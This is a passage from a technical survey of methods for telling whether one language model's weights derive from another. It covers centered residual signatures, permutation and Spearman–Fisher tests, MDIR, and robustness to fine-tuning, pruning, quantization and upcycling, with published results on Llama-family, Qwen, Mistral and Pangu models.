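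### Centered residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury's method keeps the directions that a spectrum discards. For each block, it calculates M = DU, a square matrix with one row and one column for each of the d residual coordinates. It then removes the part of M that is a multiple of the identity matrix I:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

where tr(M), the trace, is the sum of M's diagonal entries. The similarity of two blocks is the cosine between their R matrices. The method pairs up the blocks of the two models by solving an assignment problem, reduces the weight of blocks whose identity part is unusually weak, and averages the cosines to get the lineage score.

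Reordering or rescaling an MLP's hidden units does not change DU, the product of its down-projection and up-projection matrices. When Thakur and Khoury reordered the MLP units of four public fine-tuned models, the scores changed by less than 10⁻⁷. In a gated MLP, the product must use U rather than the gate matrix G, because rescaling a hidden unit changes D but not G.

### Why the identity part has to go

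An MLP in a transformer adds its output to its input, so it only has to learn a correction. Thakur and Khoury suggest that this couples U and D during training, because the update to each depends on the other. Many small updates then build up along the diagonal of DU, usually with a negative sign.

The effect is strong enough to match a trained model's up and down projections after someone has shuffled them all, using the size of the trace relative to the rest of the product. This method recovered every pair in models from six language-model families, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, but no more than 4% of pairs in untrained models. In a small image classifier, it recovered every pair when the blocks added their outputs to their inputs, but only 3% when they did not.

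The identity part therefore appears in trained residual networks whether or not they are related. On a set of small residual MLPs with 24 blocks, a score based on the trace alone has an AUROC of 0.417, slightly worse than guessing. On the same set, the score based on R perfectly separates the related pairs from the unrelated ones.

The identity part can make unrelated networks look similar. The product in the earlier two-unit example has rows (3, 2) and (0, 2). Suppose an unrelated network has a product with rows (3, 0) and (1, 2). Both products have a trace of 5, and their cosine is 0.84. Subtracting 2.5 from each diagonal entry removes the identity part, leaving (0.5, 2) and (0, −0.5) for the first network, and (0.5, 0) and (1, −0.5) for the second. The cosine then falls to 0.19.

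The effect is much smaller in the GPT-2-style models, which have 384 residual coordinates. On average, tr(M)² is 9.4 times the sum of M's squared entries, out of a maximum of 384, so the identity part accounts for about 2.4% of that sum. Two models that share only this part should have a cosine of about 0.024 before centering, and the measured average for independent models is 0.027. Centering reduces the measured average to 0.0015. This widens the margin between related and unrelated pairs, but the score separates them perfectly on this benchmark with or without centering.

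### Scores for descendants and distilled students

The table shows the centered scores for the same GPT-2-style models.

| Relation to the reference model | Pairs | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with a small merged adapter | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Trained for one more pass over the data | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30% to 70% | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
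| Distilled student | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Independent | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

The lowest score for a descendant is 0.855, from a model with 70% of its weights set to zero. The highest score for a model that is not a descendant is 0.004.

The distilled students score no higher than independent models, but distillation had little effect on their behaviour. A student chose the same next token as its teacher 79% of the time, only 1.4 percentage points more often than an independently trained model did. A test on large students that imitate their teachers closely would be more informative.

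Thakur and Khoury also compared Llama 2 7B with ten public models:

| Model | Relation to Llama 2 7B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Derived | 0.996 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Derived | 0.995 |
| Code Llama 7B | Derived | 0.336 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | Independent | 4·10⁻⁴ |
| Six other models | Independent | Within 5·10⁻⁵ of zero |

Code Llama's score is low partly because the method multiplies two matrices that both changed. The raw cosine between Code Llama and Llama 2 is 0.686 in one measurement and 0.530 in another. If U and D each changed by about that much, independently, the cosine of their product would be the square of these values, between 0.28 and 0.47. The result is still more than 800 times OpenLLaMA's score.

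OpenLLaMA's score is tiny but may not be due to chance. For random matrices of this size, an average over 32 blocks in their original order would typically be within about 4·10⁻⁵ of zero. The other six models' scores are consistent with this, while OpenLLaMA's is about ten times higher. Searching for the best pairing of blocks could produce a score this large by chance, but it would have raised the other six scores too. Whatever the cause, the difference is far too small to suggest that OpenLLaMA is a descendant.

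### Limits of the centered score

Both models must have the same number of blocks and the same width, so the score cannot be used on many pruned or expanded models. The score also covers only the matrices in the product. For a Llama-type model, DU leaves out the gate and all the attention weights, so the method would miss a model that inherited only its attention layers.

More seriously, the score assumes that both models use the same residual coordinates. Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that rotating the residual stream would destroy the similarity. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs, which is possible even in models with separate gains, scrambles R in much the same way. A low score therefore can't rule out descent until the examiner has matched the coordinates, for example by aligning the embeddings as AWM does.

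The gains can also cause a mismatch if one developer multiplies them into U, Q, K and V and another stores them separately. This affects GhostSpec and SELF as well, because singular values and eigenvalues generally change when the columns of a matrix are scaled differently. Multiplying the gains into both models' matrices before calculating any of these scores removes the mismatch.

Further training can also lower a score that is invariant to exact symmetries. In an experiment on small residual MLPs, Thakur and Khoury trained a copy specifically to lower its lineage score. The score fell to 0.084, the level of an unrelated model, while the loss rose by only 1.5%. They did not repeat this on a language model, so the increase in loss at a larger scale is unknown.

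## Statistical tests of independent training

Zhu and colleagues build controls from the base model itself, rather than from other models, by putting its hidden units in many random orders. They then check whether the suspect model matches the original order better than the random ones. This gives a p-value with a mathematical guarantee, under assumptions that ordinary training usually meets.

### Why reordering can replace retraining

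Ideally, an examiner would retrain the base model many times from new random weights and count how often the result resembled the suspect model as closely as the real base model does. That is too expensive for a model with billions of parameters, but the examiner can reorder the base model's hidden units to make suitable substitutes for the retrained models with very little computation.

Suppose an MLP has three hidden units whose starting weights, a, b and c, are drawn from the same distribution. The draw was equally likely to produce them in any order. If training turns (a, b, c) into (a*, b*, c*), the same training would have turned (c, a, b) into (c*, a*, b*). All six orders of the trained units were therefore equally likely, and an examiner can write down the other five without any training. An independent suspect model's weights don't depend on which order came up, so the original order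 has a one in six chance of matching them best.

Statisticians call these copies exchangeable, which means that listing them in a different order doesn't change their joint distribution. They aren't independent of one another, because they all contain the same units.

The general argument needs two assumptions about the base model. Its starting weights must be equally likely in every order of the hidden units, which is true of the usual ways of drawing them. Training must also treat all hidden units alike. If π is a reordering and A is the training process, this means that A(π(start)) = π(A(start)). Gradient descent and Adam both have this property. Together, the assumptions give

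π(base) = π(A(start)) = A(π(start)), which has the same distribution as A(start) = base

If the suspect is independent of the base model, replacing the base model with a reordered copy doesn't change the joint distribution of the pair. The score for the original order is then equally likely to take any rank among the scores for the copies, so the p-value is exact. This holds for any training data, because the data enter the argument only as part of A.

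Zhu and colleagues point out that the proof requires no assumptions about how the suspect model was trained. Broken assumptions could cause a false positive only if the order of hidden units were meaningful in both models, for example if both developers sorted the units by importance after training. An extended version of the proof covers dropout, which switches off random units during training, because every unit is equally likely to be switched off.

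### The permutation test

The simplest version of the test measures the distance between the two models' weights in each layer, adds up the distances and puts a minus sign in front, so that closer models score higher. It then repeats the calculation for T random reorderings of the base model, which cover both the MLP units and the residual coordinates. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the original) / (T + 1)

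with ties broken at random.

Zhu and colleagues used 99 copies, so their lowest possible p-value was 0.01. A p-value of one in a million would take at least 999,999 copies, and each copy would require comparing billions of weights.

Implementations of the test should use the formula above instead of the printed algorithm, which makes every p-value too small by 1/(T + 1). In both the preprint and the conference version, the algorithm subtracts from 1 the share of scores at or below the original's, counting the original itself. With 99 copies, the lowest possible p-value becomes 0, and a cut-off of 0.01 flags 2% of independent pairs instead of 1%. The error probably affects only the printed steps, because the theorem in the paper gives the correct range and the published results go no lower than 0.01. The minus sign is also necessary, because without it closely related models would get p-values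 near 1.

Earlier research found raw distance unreliable because some related models are further apart than some unrelated ones. The permutation test largely avoids this problem. Its reordered copies contain exactly the same weights as the original, so a difference in overall scale between two models affects all the distances in much the same way.

### A faster test

To get much smaller p-values, Zhu and colleagues replace the random reorderings with a single matching for each block:

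1. Compute the cosine similarity between every row of one model's up projection and every row of the other's, then solve the assignment problem to pair up the hidden units.
2. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the units' numbers in one model and their partners' numbers in the other. If d is the difference between a unit's number and its partner's, and there are h units, r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)).
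3. Convert r to t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²)), and find the probability that a t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom exceeds it.
4. Combine the p-values from all blocks using Fisher's method.

Reordering the base model's units reorders the matching in the same way, so if the models are independent, every matching is equally likely. In that case r has the same known distribution for any pair of models, and the examiner can look up the p-value instead of simulating it.

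For example, suppose units 1 to 5 have partners 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so r is 0.9 and t is 3.58, and the t-distribution gives a p-value of 0.019. Five of the 120 possible orders have a correlation of at least 0.9, so the exact p-value is 5/120, or 0.042. The t-distribution is a poor approximation for five units but a close one for the 11,008 units in each block of a 7B Llama, except at extremely small p-values, where precision hardly matters.

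With that many units, the correlation between independent models typically stays within about 0.01 of zero. If further training left only 5% of the units matched to their original counterparts, and the rest matched at random, the correlation would be about 0.05, giving a p-value of about 8·10⁻⁸ from a single block.

Fisher's method calculates −2Σ ln p over the blocks and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per block. Suppose each of 32 blocks has a p-value of 0.1, which is unremarkable on its own. The statistic is −2 × 32 × ln 0.1 = 147.4. With 64 degrees of freedom, its expected value is 64, and the combined p-value is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸.

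This calculation requires the blocks' p-values to be independent of one another under the null hypothesis, and they are, because each block's hidden units can be in any order regardless of the order in the other blocks. But a small combined value doesn't mean that every block is related. If one block had a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ and the other 31 were typical of independent models, the combined value would still be about 6·10⁻¹⁶.

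A variant of the test matches units by their activations on random token sequences instead of by their weights. The printed steps for the Spearman and Fisher calculations use the correct tails in both versions of the paper.

### Results on published models

Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on 21 models with the 7B Llama design, which form 210 pairs, 69 of them related. Both fast tests gave every related pair a p-value at or below 2.2·10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that standard 64-bit arithmetic handles at full precision. The p-values for the 141 independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B, where "floor" marks values at that limit.

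| Model | Relation to Llama 2 7B | Distance, 99 copies | Matched weights | Matched activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Independent | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | Independent | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Amber | Independent | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA | Independent | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Derived | 0.01 | Floor | Floor |
| Orca 2 | Derived | 0.01 | Floor | Floor |
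| Code Llama | Derived | 0.01 | Floor | Floor |
| Llemma | Derived | 0.01 | Floor | Floor |

OpenLLaMA shows no sign of a relationship to Llama 2 here, although its REEF score against Llama 2 is nearly the same as a true descendant's. Llemma still has the lowest reportable p-value after 750 billion tokens of further training.

The team also tested Miqu-70B, a leaked model that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed had come from his company. Its p-value against Llama 2 70B is the smallest the test can report. Two other models with the same layer sizes, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, have p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. The Miqu result is far stronger evidence of a link to Llama 2 than the shared pattern of under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo found in Mistral's "medium" model, but it applies to the leaked weights and not necessarily to the model Mistral sold.

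### The robust matching test

Reordering a derived model's hidden units destroys the evidence these tests rely on, so the p-value looks like that of an independent model. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that compares two matchings of the models' hidden units with each other, instead of comparing one matching with the original order.

The test runs the same text through both models and records the outputs of each hidden unit's gate row and up row. It matches the models' units once using the gate outputs and again using the up outputs, then calculates the Spearman correlation between the two matchings. A unit's gate and up rows have to move together when units are reordered, so the two matchings still agree afterwards. For instance, if a derived model has the base model's units in reverse order, both matchings will pair the first unit with the last.

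The team tested altered copies of Llama 2, Vicuna 1.5 and Nous-Hermes that produce the same outputs as the originals. The two fast tests detected no relationship to Llama 2, with p-values from 0.24 to 0.86. HuRef's invariants also fell to 0.16 or less, about the same as for independent models. The robust test still detected the relationship, with the minimum p-value for all three copies.

The proof for the exact tests doesn't cover this test. Reordering the base model's units changes both matchings in the same way and leaves their agreement unchanged, so random reorderings can't show how much agreement to expect by chance. Suppose two independent models each learn a unit whose gate row responds to legal language and whose up row responds to dates. Both matchings might pair these units, even though the models share no weights. Whether this happens often enough to matter has to be tested empirically.

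The 141 independent pairs apparently did not converge. Their scores are close to evenly spread, both for single blocks and for whole models. Even a little convergence would have been visible. If the two matchings agreed on 1% of the units in every block and were otherwise unrelated, the combined score for a 32-block model would typically be around 10⁻⁸.

The 141 pairs, drawn from only 21 models, are too few to show how often independent models would score below a threshold such as one in a thousand. A score of 10⁻³⁰⁰ is therefore not a real probability of error, although it is far below any score seen in independent models.

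### Two models that differ only in seed and data order

The pair of 7B OLMo-style models is a stricter check. Zhu and colleagues compared them at four points during training:

| Tokens of training | Matched weights | Matched activations | Distance | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.641 | 0.119 | 0.07 | 0.809 |
| 1 billion | 0.789 | 0.483 | 0.06 | 0.443 |
| 10 billion | 0.707 | 0.277 | 0.93 | 0.343 |
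| 18 billion | 0.819 | 0.141 | 0.64 | 0.027 |

The proof already guarantees the first three tests, so the control matters most for the robust test. That test's final value of 0.027 is unremarkable by itself, since at least one of 16 values should fall below 0.05 about half the time. But its value drops at every checkpoint, as it would if the models were slowly learning similar units. Four checkpoints of one pair are too few to distinguish a trend from chance. Repeating the comparison after a trillion tokens would be a valuable test, and none of the 141 published pairs can replace it, because their developers used different recipes.

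### Detection after retraining an MLP

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the MLPs of Vicuna 1.5, one at a time, with randomly initialized MLPs twice as wide. They trained each new MLP for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old one's outputs on random inputs. The robust test still linked the new MLPs to the corresponding blocks of Llama 2. For 31 of the 32 blocks, the score was between 10⁻⁶¹⁴ and 10⁻¹⁷⁴. For block 31, where the new MLP had also failed to imitate the old one well, it was 10⁻²⁶.

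The paper presents this as robustness, but it also changes what a low score means. None of the new MLP's weights came from the old one, so this is distillation of a single layer. The null hypothesis is supposed to treat a distilled model as independent. Imitating a gated MLP closely enough apparently reproduces its individual units, though in a new order. The exact tests depend on the original order, so they shouldn't detect this kind of copying.

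The test for models with plain MLPs deliberately uses this effect. It trains a gated MLP to imitate each model's MLP, then compares the two gated MLPs. The result is 3·10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and one of its fine-tunes, and between 0.36 and 0.77 for three independent pairs.

Imitating a model layer by layer requires access to its internal vectors, which in practice means having its weights. A low robust score is therefore evidence that someone used the base model, even if they copied no weights. Ordinary distillation probably wouldn't produce a low score, because it uses only the final outputs and gives the student no direct information about individual layers. However, the paper doesn't test the robust score on a language model trained by distillation from random initial weights.

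### What a rejected null hypothesis leaves open

Rejecting the null hypothesis doesn't show which model came first. Code Llama and Vicuna 1.5 both descend from Llama 2, not from each other, yet their p-value is at the floor, as it is for every other related pair. Zhu and colleagues list this as a limitation.

A p-value doesn't show how one model was made from another. Vicuna 1.5 and Llemma give the same result when tested against Llama 2, although Llemma had about 2,000 times as much further training. A p-value depends on the number of hidden units and blocks as well as the strength of the relationship, so it doesn't measure how closely two models are related.

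Two models may also share only a small part of their weights. In the first block of StripedHyena-Nous-7B, the Q and V matrices match those of Mistral-7B, with p-values of 6·10⁻¹⁹⁰ and 2·10⁻¹¹⁴, while the gate and up projections show no sign of a relationship, with p-values of 0.52 and 0.72. P-values for individual matrices have a weaker guarantee than those for MLP units. In Q and K, for example, rotary encoding assigns each row a rotation rate, so the order of the rows isn't entirely arbitrary. The robust test can also compare every block of one model with every block of another, which is how the team traced the pruned Llama 3.2 models to Llama 3.1 8B.

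Shared ancestry also doesn't establish wrongdoing. Meta's licence for Llama 2 allows other developers to build on it, so Miqu's descent from Llama 2 is not by itself evidence of misconduct. Checking whether a developer kept to the licence or described a model honestly requires documents rather than weights.

When a p-value is as small as 10⁻³⁰⁸, a mislabelled file or an upload of the wrong model is a far more likely source of error than chance. An examiner therefore gains more from checking where the files came from than from calculating a smaller p-value.

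### Extending the test to rotations

Zhang and Goldstein take a different approach to the p-value in their method, MDIR. It fits the best rotation between the two models' embeddings of shared tokens, then finds the reordering of the n residual coordinates that is closest to this rotation. The closeness c, calculated as the trace of a matrix product, is n for a perfect match. If the fitted rotation between independent models is equally likely to be any rotation, then approximately

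p ≤ n! · e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! accounts for the search through every possible order. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, the bound drops below 1 when c exceeds about 245, or 6% of its maximum.

Zhu and colleagues tried to undo rotations by fitting them directly, but found a fitted rotation also aligned independent models. MDIR avoids this problem by measuring how closely the fitted rotation resembles a simple reordering, instead of how well it aligns the embeddings. The drawback is that its p-value won't detect a derived model whose residual stream has been rotated.

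The assumptions behind MDIR's p-value are also harder to meet than those of the permutation test. The proof that all rotations are equally likely applies to embeddings whose values are random and Gaussian, as they are before training. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that training with AdamW doesn't fully preserve this rotational symmetry. The permutation test requires only symmetry under reordering, which AdamW preserves.

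MDIR correctly classifies every pair in the benchmark by Shao and colleagues, using any cut-off from 0.001 down to 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵. The MDIR paper also compares 25 models, including Pangu Pro MoE, whose origin it lists as unclear, but its discussion of the results draws no conclusion about that model's ancestry.

The most informative control used four models with 291 million parameters, one for each combination of two random seeds and two training datasets. MDIR found a clear match between models with the same seed and different data, and no significant match between models with different seeds. The attention matrices of the unmatched pairs still shared some block-like patterns, which the paper attributes to similar learned features. The same-seed matches also independently support Tong and colleagues' claim that a model's random initialization stays detectable through training, at least in small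 models trained on 5 to 12 billion tokens.

MDIR's bound can miss evidence that counting matched coordinates would detect. Zhang and Goldstein gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a new tokenizer and zero-initialized embeddings, then continued training it. After 1.6 billion tokens, the method matched 110 of the 896 coordinates correctly, but its p-value wasn't significant. If every order were equally likely, the chance of at least 110 coordinates landing in their original places would be below 10⁻¹⁷⁸. By 3.3 billion tokens, 828 coordinates matched and the reported p-value was 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰.

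### Exact tests without the suspect's weights

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a different source of randomness, the order of the training data. Language models retain recent examples better than early ones, so a model derived from the base should tend to give higher probabilities to text that appeared late in the base model's training. The test calculates the Spearman correlation between these probabilities and each example's position in the base model's training. If the base model's developer shuffled the data at random, the p-value is exact for any suspect that is independent of that training run.

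Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases. The examiner doesn't need the suspect's weights but needs the base model's training data in its original order, which few developers publish. The version of the test with the strongest results also requires the probabilities that the suspect assigns to text.

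This null hypothesis is about the training run rather than the starting weights. Text written by the base model can carry traces of the order of its training data, and the paper uses these traces to identify the source of a text. A student model trained on enough of that text could therefore pick up the same traces without inheriting any weights. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows a connection to the base model, but doesn't by itself distinguish descent from distillation.

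Other tests based on outputs have weaker null hypotheses. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether several candidate models are equally close to the suspect's answers. A small p-value shows that one candidate is closer than the rest, which could also happen if it and the suspect were trained independently on similar data. *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing* (2025) searches for meaningless prefixes that make the base model produce a chosen token, then checks whether they also work on the suspect. It gets small p-values for fine-tunes of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If the search doesn't include an unrelated model for comparison, the prefixes sometimes work on models that aren't closely related to the base.

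## What survives heavy retraining, pruning and changes of architecture

Retraining a base model gradually changes its individual weights. Pruning deletes some weights, and a change of architecture moves them into a new design. Both can leave the surviving weights almost unchanged, but they make it harder to match those weights to the base model's. The descendants that are hardest to recognize have usually been retrained as well as pruned or redesigned.

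### AWM's results by type of change

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM, which aligns two models by their embeddings and compares their Q and K matrices, on ten descendants for each of six kinds of change. For each descendant, they report how many standard deviations separate its score from the average score of their 90 unrelated pairs. An exact copy is about 355 standard deviations from that average, and each standard deviation equals about 0.28 percentage points of AWM score.

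| Change to the base model | Average separation | Lowest separation | Descendant with the lowest | Its approximate AWM score | Its HuRef separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 355.3 | 355.2 | Five tied | 100% | 44.5 or more |
| Fine-tuning | 353.8 | 343.1 | Llama 2 13B Estopia | 97% | 43.1 |
| Adding images, audio or video | 334.6 | 290.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82% | 24.3 |
| Upcycling | 287.6 | 150.2 | MiniCPM-MoE | 42% | 11.4 |
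| Pruning | 267.2 | 12.1 | Llama 3.2 1B | 4% | 0.3 |
| Continued pretraining | 219.2 | 135.2 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 38% | 0.6 |

Even after Qwen2.5-Coder's 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, AWM separates it from unrelated pairs by 135.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.57 for HuRef. AWM's weakest result by far is 12.14 standard deviations, for Llama 3.2 1B. The next lowest is 106.29, for Llama 3.2 3B.

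### Why a separation is not a probability

The scores of unrelated pairs don't follow a normal distribution. The highest-scoring unrelated pair, two versions of OpenLLaMA, is about four standard deviations above the average. If the scores were normally distributed, the chance of seeing even one pair score that high among 90 would be less than 1%. So we can't assume that a score 12.14 standard deviations above the average would occur by chance only about three times in 10³⁴, as it would under a normal distribution.

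Cantelli's inequality gives a limit that holds for a distribution of any shape. The probability of a score at least z standard deviations above the average is at most

1/(1 + z²)

The limit is about 1 in 150 for Llama 3.2 1B and 1 in 18,000 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Even these limits hold only if the average and standard deviation are the true values for the kind of pair being compared. Zeng and colleagues estimated both from only 20 models, and always compared models of similar size. AWM has more chances to find a good match when it compares a 16-block model with a 32-block one, so a better control for Llama 3.2 1B would be to compare an unrelated model of its size with the same 8B base.

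### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning usually change the weights very little and keep their shapes, apart from a few extra vocabulary rows, so every weight comparison remains possible. All ten fine-tuned models have AWM scores above 96%, and all ten models trained with reinforcement learning score above 99.9%.

Scores based on activations track the amount of retraining less closely. Liu and colleagues compared several relatives of Llama 2 with its chat version using FNF, their method based on groups of neurons that activate together. Code Llama scores 0.92 after 500 billion tokens of further training, but Vicuna 1.5 scores 0.60 after 370 million. Vicuna also has the lowest CKA score in the group, 0.74, so a low activation score is not evidence of long retraining.

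### Continued pretraining

Long training on new text keeps the layout but moves the weights much further. The approximate AWM scores below come from the published separations.

| Descendant | Further training, in tokens | AWM score | HuRef separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 500 billion | 76% | 39.5 |
| Llemma 7B | 700 to 750 billion | 71% | 8.2 |
| CodeGemma 2B | 500 billion | 56% | 29.0 |
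| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 trillion | 50% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5.5 trillion | 38% | 0.6 |

The number of tokens used in further training only roughly predicts how much similarity a model loses. The two CodeGemma models had the same amount of further training, but the smaller one ended up less similar to its base. Qwen2.5-Coder had more than five times as much further training as Qwen2.5-Math, yet scores only 12 points lower. HuRef fails to match both Qwen models to their bases, probably because it multiplies weight matrices together, which compounds the changes.

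The exact tests by Zhu and colleagues, which rely on the order of the hidden units, still link Llemma to Llama 2. They did not run these tests on Qwen2.5-Coder, which would be a harder case.

### Quantization

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. Suppose the weights are normally distributed and the allowed values are evenly spaced over four standard deviations on either side of zero. The cosine between the rounded and original weights is then about 0.99996 with 8 bits (256 values) and still about 0.99 with 4 bits (16 values). An examiner has to convert the stored codes back to ordinary numbers first, but can then use any of the weight comparisons.

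A few scores are much more sensitive to quantization than the cosine. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues' score based on singular directions is 0.947 with 8-bit storage but 0.357 with 4-bit storage. When two singular values are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can rotate their singular directions by a large angle. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* reports that HuRef's score survives GPTQ, a common quantization method, on most models but is unstable on OLMo-2-7B.

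### Setting individual weights to zero

Unstructured pruning sets selected weights to zero and leaves the shapes of the matrices alone. The cosine with the original is then the square root of the share of the squared weights that remains:

cos = √(sum of squares of the kept weights / sum of squares of all the weights)

Pruning methods tend to remove small weights, which have little effect on the cosine similarity between the original and pruned models. If the weights are normally distributed, the smallest half by magnitude make up only 7% of the sum of squares, and removing them leaves a cosine similarity of 0.96. Removing the smallest 70% leaves 0.88.

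Wang and colleagues measured somewhat lower values, 0.91 at 50% pruning and 0.78 at 70%, on copies of Llama 2 7B that had also been retrained after pruning. Their method, GhostSpec, gives these copies 0.973 and 0.965, barely below its score of 0.976 for an exact copy.

### Removing layers or units

Depth pruning deletes whole blocks, while width pruning makes the matrices smaller by deleting hidden units, attention heads or residual coordinates. The raw cosine fails on width-pruned models. Wang and colleagues report a value of 0 for two Sheared LLaMA models, which are pruned versions of Llama 2 7B.

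After pruning, a model's remaining weights can still be very similar to the original's. Nvidia made two 4B Minitron models from Llama 3.1 8B, one by removing layers and the other by narrowing them, and both have AWM scores of about 97%. Sheared LLaMA 1.3B scores about 89% straight after pruning and 84% after further training, so removing four fifths of the parameters reduces similarity relatively little. Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta pruned and then trained with distillation, scores only 4%, probably because of the heavy retraining.

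Comparing activations can fail in a different way. Liu and colleagues removed half the parameters of Llama 2 chat and Vicuna 1.5 by several methods. After depth pruning, CKA remained at 0.9996 and 0.91 for the two models. After one kind of width pruning, it fell to 0.28 and 0.001, while FNF gave 0.50 and 0.68. They note that heavy pruning with a poorly suited method can damage how a model functions, and a damaged model's activations are weaker evidence of where its weights came from.

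### Localized testing

Localized testing compares every block of one model with every block of the other, not just the one in the same position. Zhu and colleagues do this with their robust test, which matches hidden units by their activity on the same text. Each unit's activity is a list with one number per token, whatever the model's width, so the test also works on narrowed models. If one MLP has fewer hidden units than the other, the test pads the smaller one with rows of zeros.

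Comparing each of the 32 blocks of Llama 3.1 8B with each of the 28 blocks of Llama 3.2 3B takes 896 tests. Results below 10⁻⁴ counted as matches. If the results behave like p-values, that cut-off should produce about 0.09 false matches across all the tests.

| Pruned model | Parent | Blocks matched | Parent blocks without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28 of 28 | 11, 17, 23, 29 |
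| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 13 of 16 | 7, 8, 10, 11, 13, 14, 16, 17, 19, 20, 22–30 |
| Sheared LLaMA 2.7B | Llama 2 7B | 32 of 32 | None |
| Sheared LLaMA 1.3B | Llama 2 7B | 23 of 24 | 9, 11, 13–15, 23, 24, 26, 30 |
| Minitron 4B Depth | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 16 | 16–31 |

In every model, the matched blocks are in the same order as in the parent, and some matches show how the developer chose which blocks to keep. Llama 3.2 3B lacks every sixth block of the parent from block 11 onwards. In Llama 3.2 1B, blocks 7 to 11 match the parent's blocks 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21. If that spacing continued, the three unmatched blocks, 12 to 14, would come from blocks 24, 27 and 30. The test can't confirm this, perhaps because retraining changed those blocks too much.

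None of the 868 other comparisons in the 3B grid passed the cut-off, which makes them a useful control. However, they all involve two related models, and Zhu and colleagues don't report a full grid for independent models of different shapes.

The matching also shows which hidden units a pruned model kept. Each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units, compared with 8,192 in Llama 3.2 3B. In the first block, the matched units are spread across the full range of 14,336 positions, so Meta did not just keep the first 8,192.

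### Layers taken from another model

When only some of a model's layers come from another model, averaging similarity over the whole model can hide the match, so the examiner should test each block and even each matrix separately.

Zhu and colleagues found that the down projection in the first block of StripedHyena-Nous-7B matches Mistral-7B's, with a p-value of 6·10⁻⁸⁰. Q and V also match, K matches less strongly (p = 1.5·10⁻⁷), and O is borderline (p = 0.01). The gate and up projections don't match.

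These values do not look like those of an unchanged copy. In a matrix with 4,096 rows, the p-value of 6·10⁻¹⁹⁰ for Q corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between the row numbers of matched rows, compared with 1 for an unchanged copy. The weights may have changed a lot since the models diverged, or only some of them may come from Mistral. The down projection also matches without the other two MLP matrices, which is odd because all three normally share one order of hidden units. The paper doesn't explain this mismatch.

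Comparing the embedding matrices gives a p-value of 1.6·10⁻¹⁶, which is harder to interpret. Each row of an embedding matrix belongs to a token, and the tokenizer fixes the order of the rows. Two independent models with the same tokenizer share that order, so the proof behind the p-value doesn't cover this comparison.

### Upcycling

*Router Upcycling* (2025) describes the standard way to turn a dense model into a mixture of experts, which is to copy its MLP into every expert and add a randomly initialized router that selects the experts for each token. The attention layers keep their shapes, which is why AWM identifies all ten upcycled models in its test. Raw cosine similarity does much worse. Wang and colleagues report a score of 0.02 for Camelidae-8x7B, an upcycled descendant of Llama 2, while GhostSpec, which also compares attention layers, gives it 0.976.

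The experts can still provide evidence, depending on how the developer made them:

| Method | Starting weights of each expert | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A full copy of the base MLP | Each expert with the whole base MLP |
| Noise | A copy with random changes to some weights | The same, with a lower score |
| Drop | A copy with some weights redrawn at random | The weights that were kept |
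| Fine-grained | A slice of the base MLP's hidden units | Each expert's units with all the base's units |

*SPRI* (2026) describes the noise and drop methods, which developers use to make the experts differ. If a developer redraws half of an expert's weights at their original scale, the expert's cosine similarity with the base MLP starts at 0.5, but the other half of its weights match the base MLP's exactly until training changes them.

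*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) illustrates the fine-grained method by splitting an MLP's hidden units into two halves and copying each half, which produces four experts half as wide as the original. *Marco-MoE* (2026) combines slicing with the drop method and multiplies the sliced matrices by the cube root of the number of experts. This scaling doesn't affect cosine similarity, but an examiner comparing standard deviations would have to allow for it.

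Upcycled models differ in how much their attention layers have changed. The LLaMA-MoE models, made from Llama 2 7B, have AWM scores of about 92% to 94%, while Qwen1.5-MoE scores 49% and MiniCPM-MoE 42%.

Wang and colleagues also applied GhostSpec to Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, which is alleged to derive from Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu scores 0.93 against Qwen2.5-14B and 0.95 against a fine-tune of that model. But Llama 2 13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which come from different developers, score 0.78 against each other. The result adds some support to the allegation, though Wang and colleagues say confirming it would take further evidence.

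### Added image or audio input

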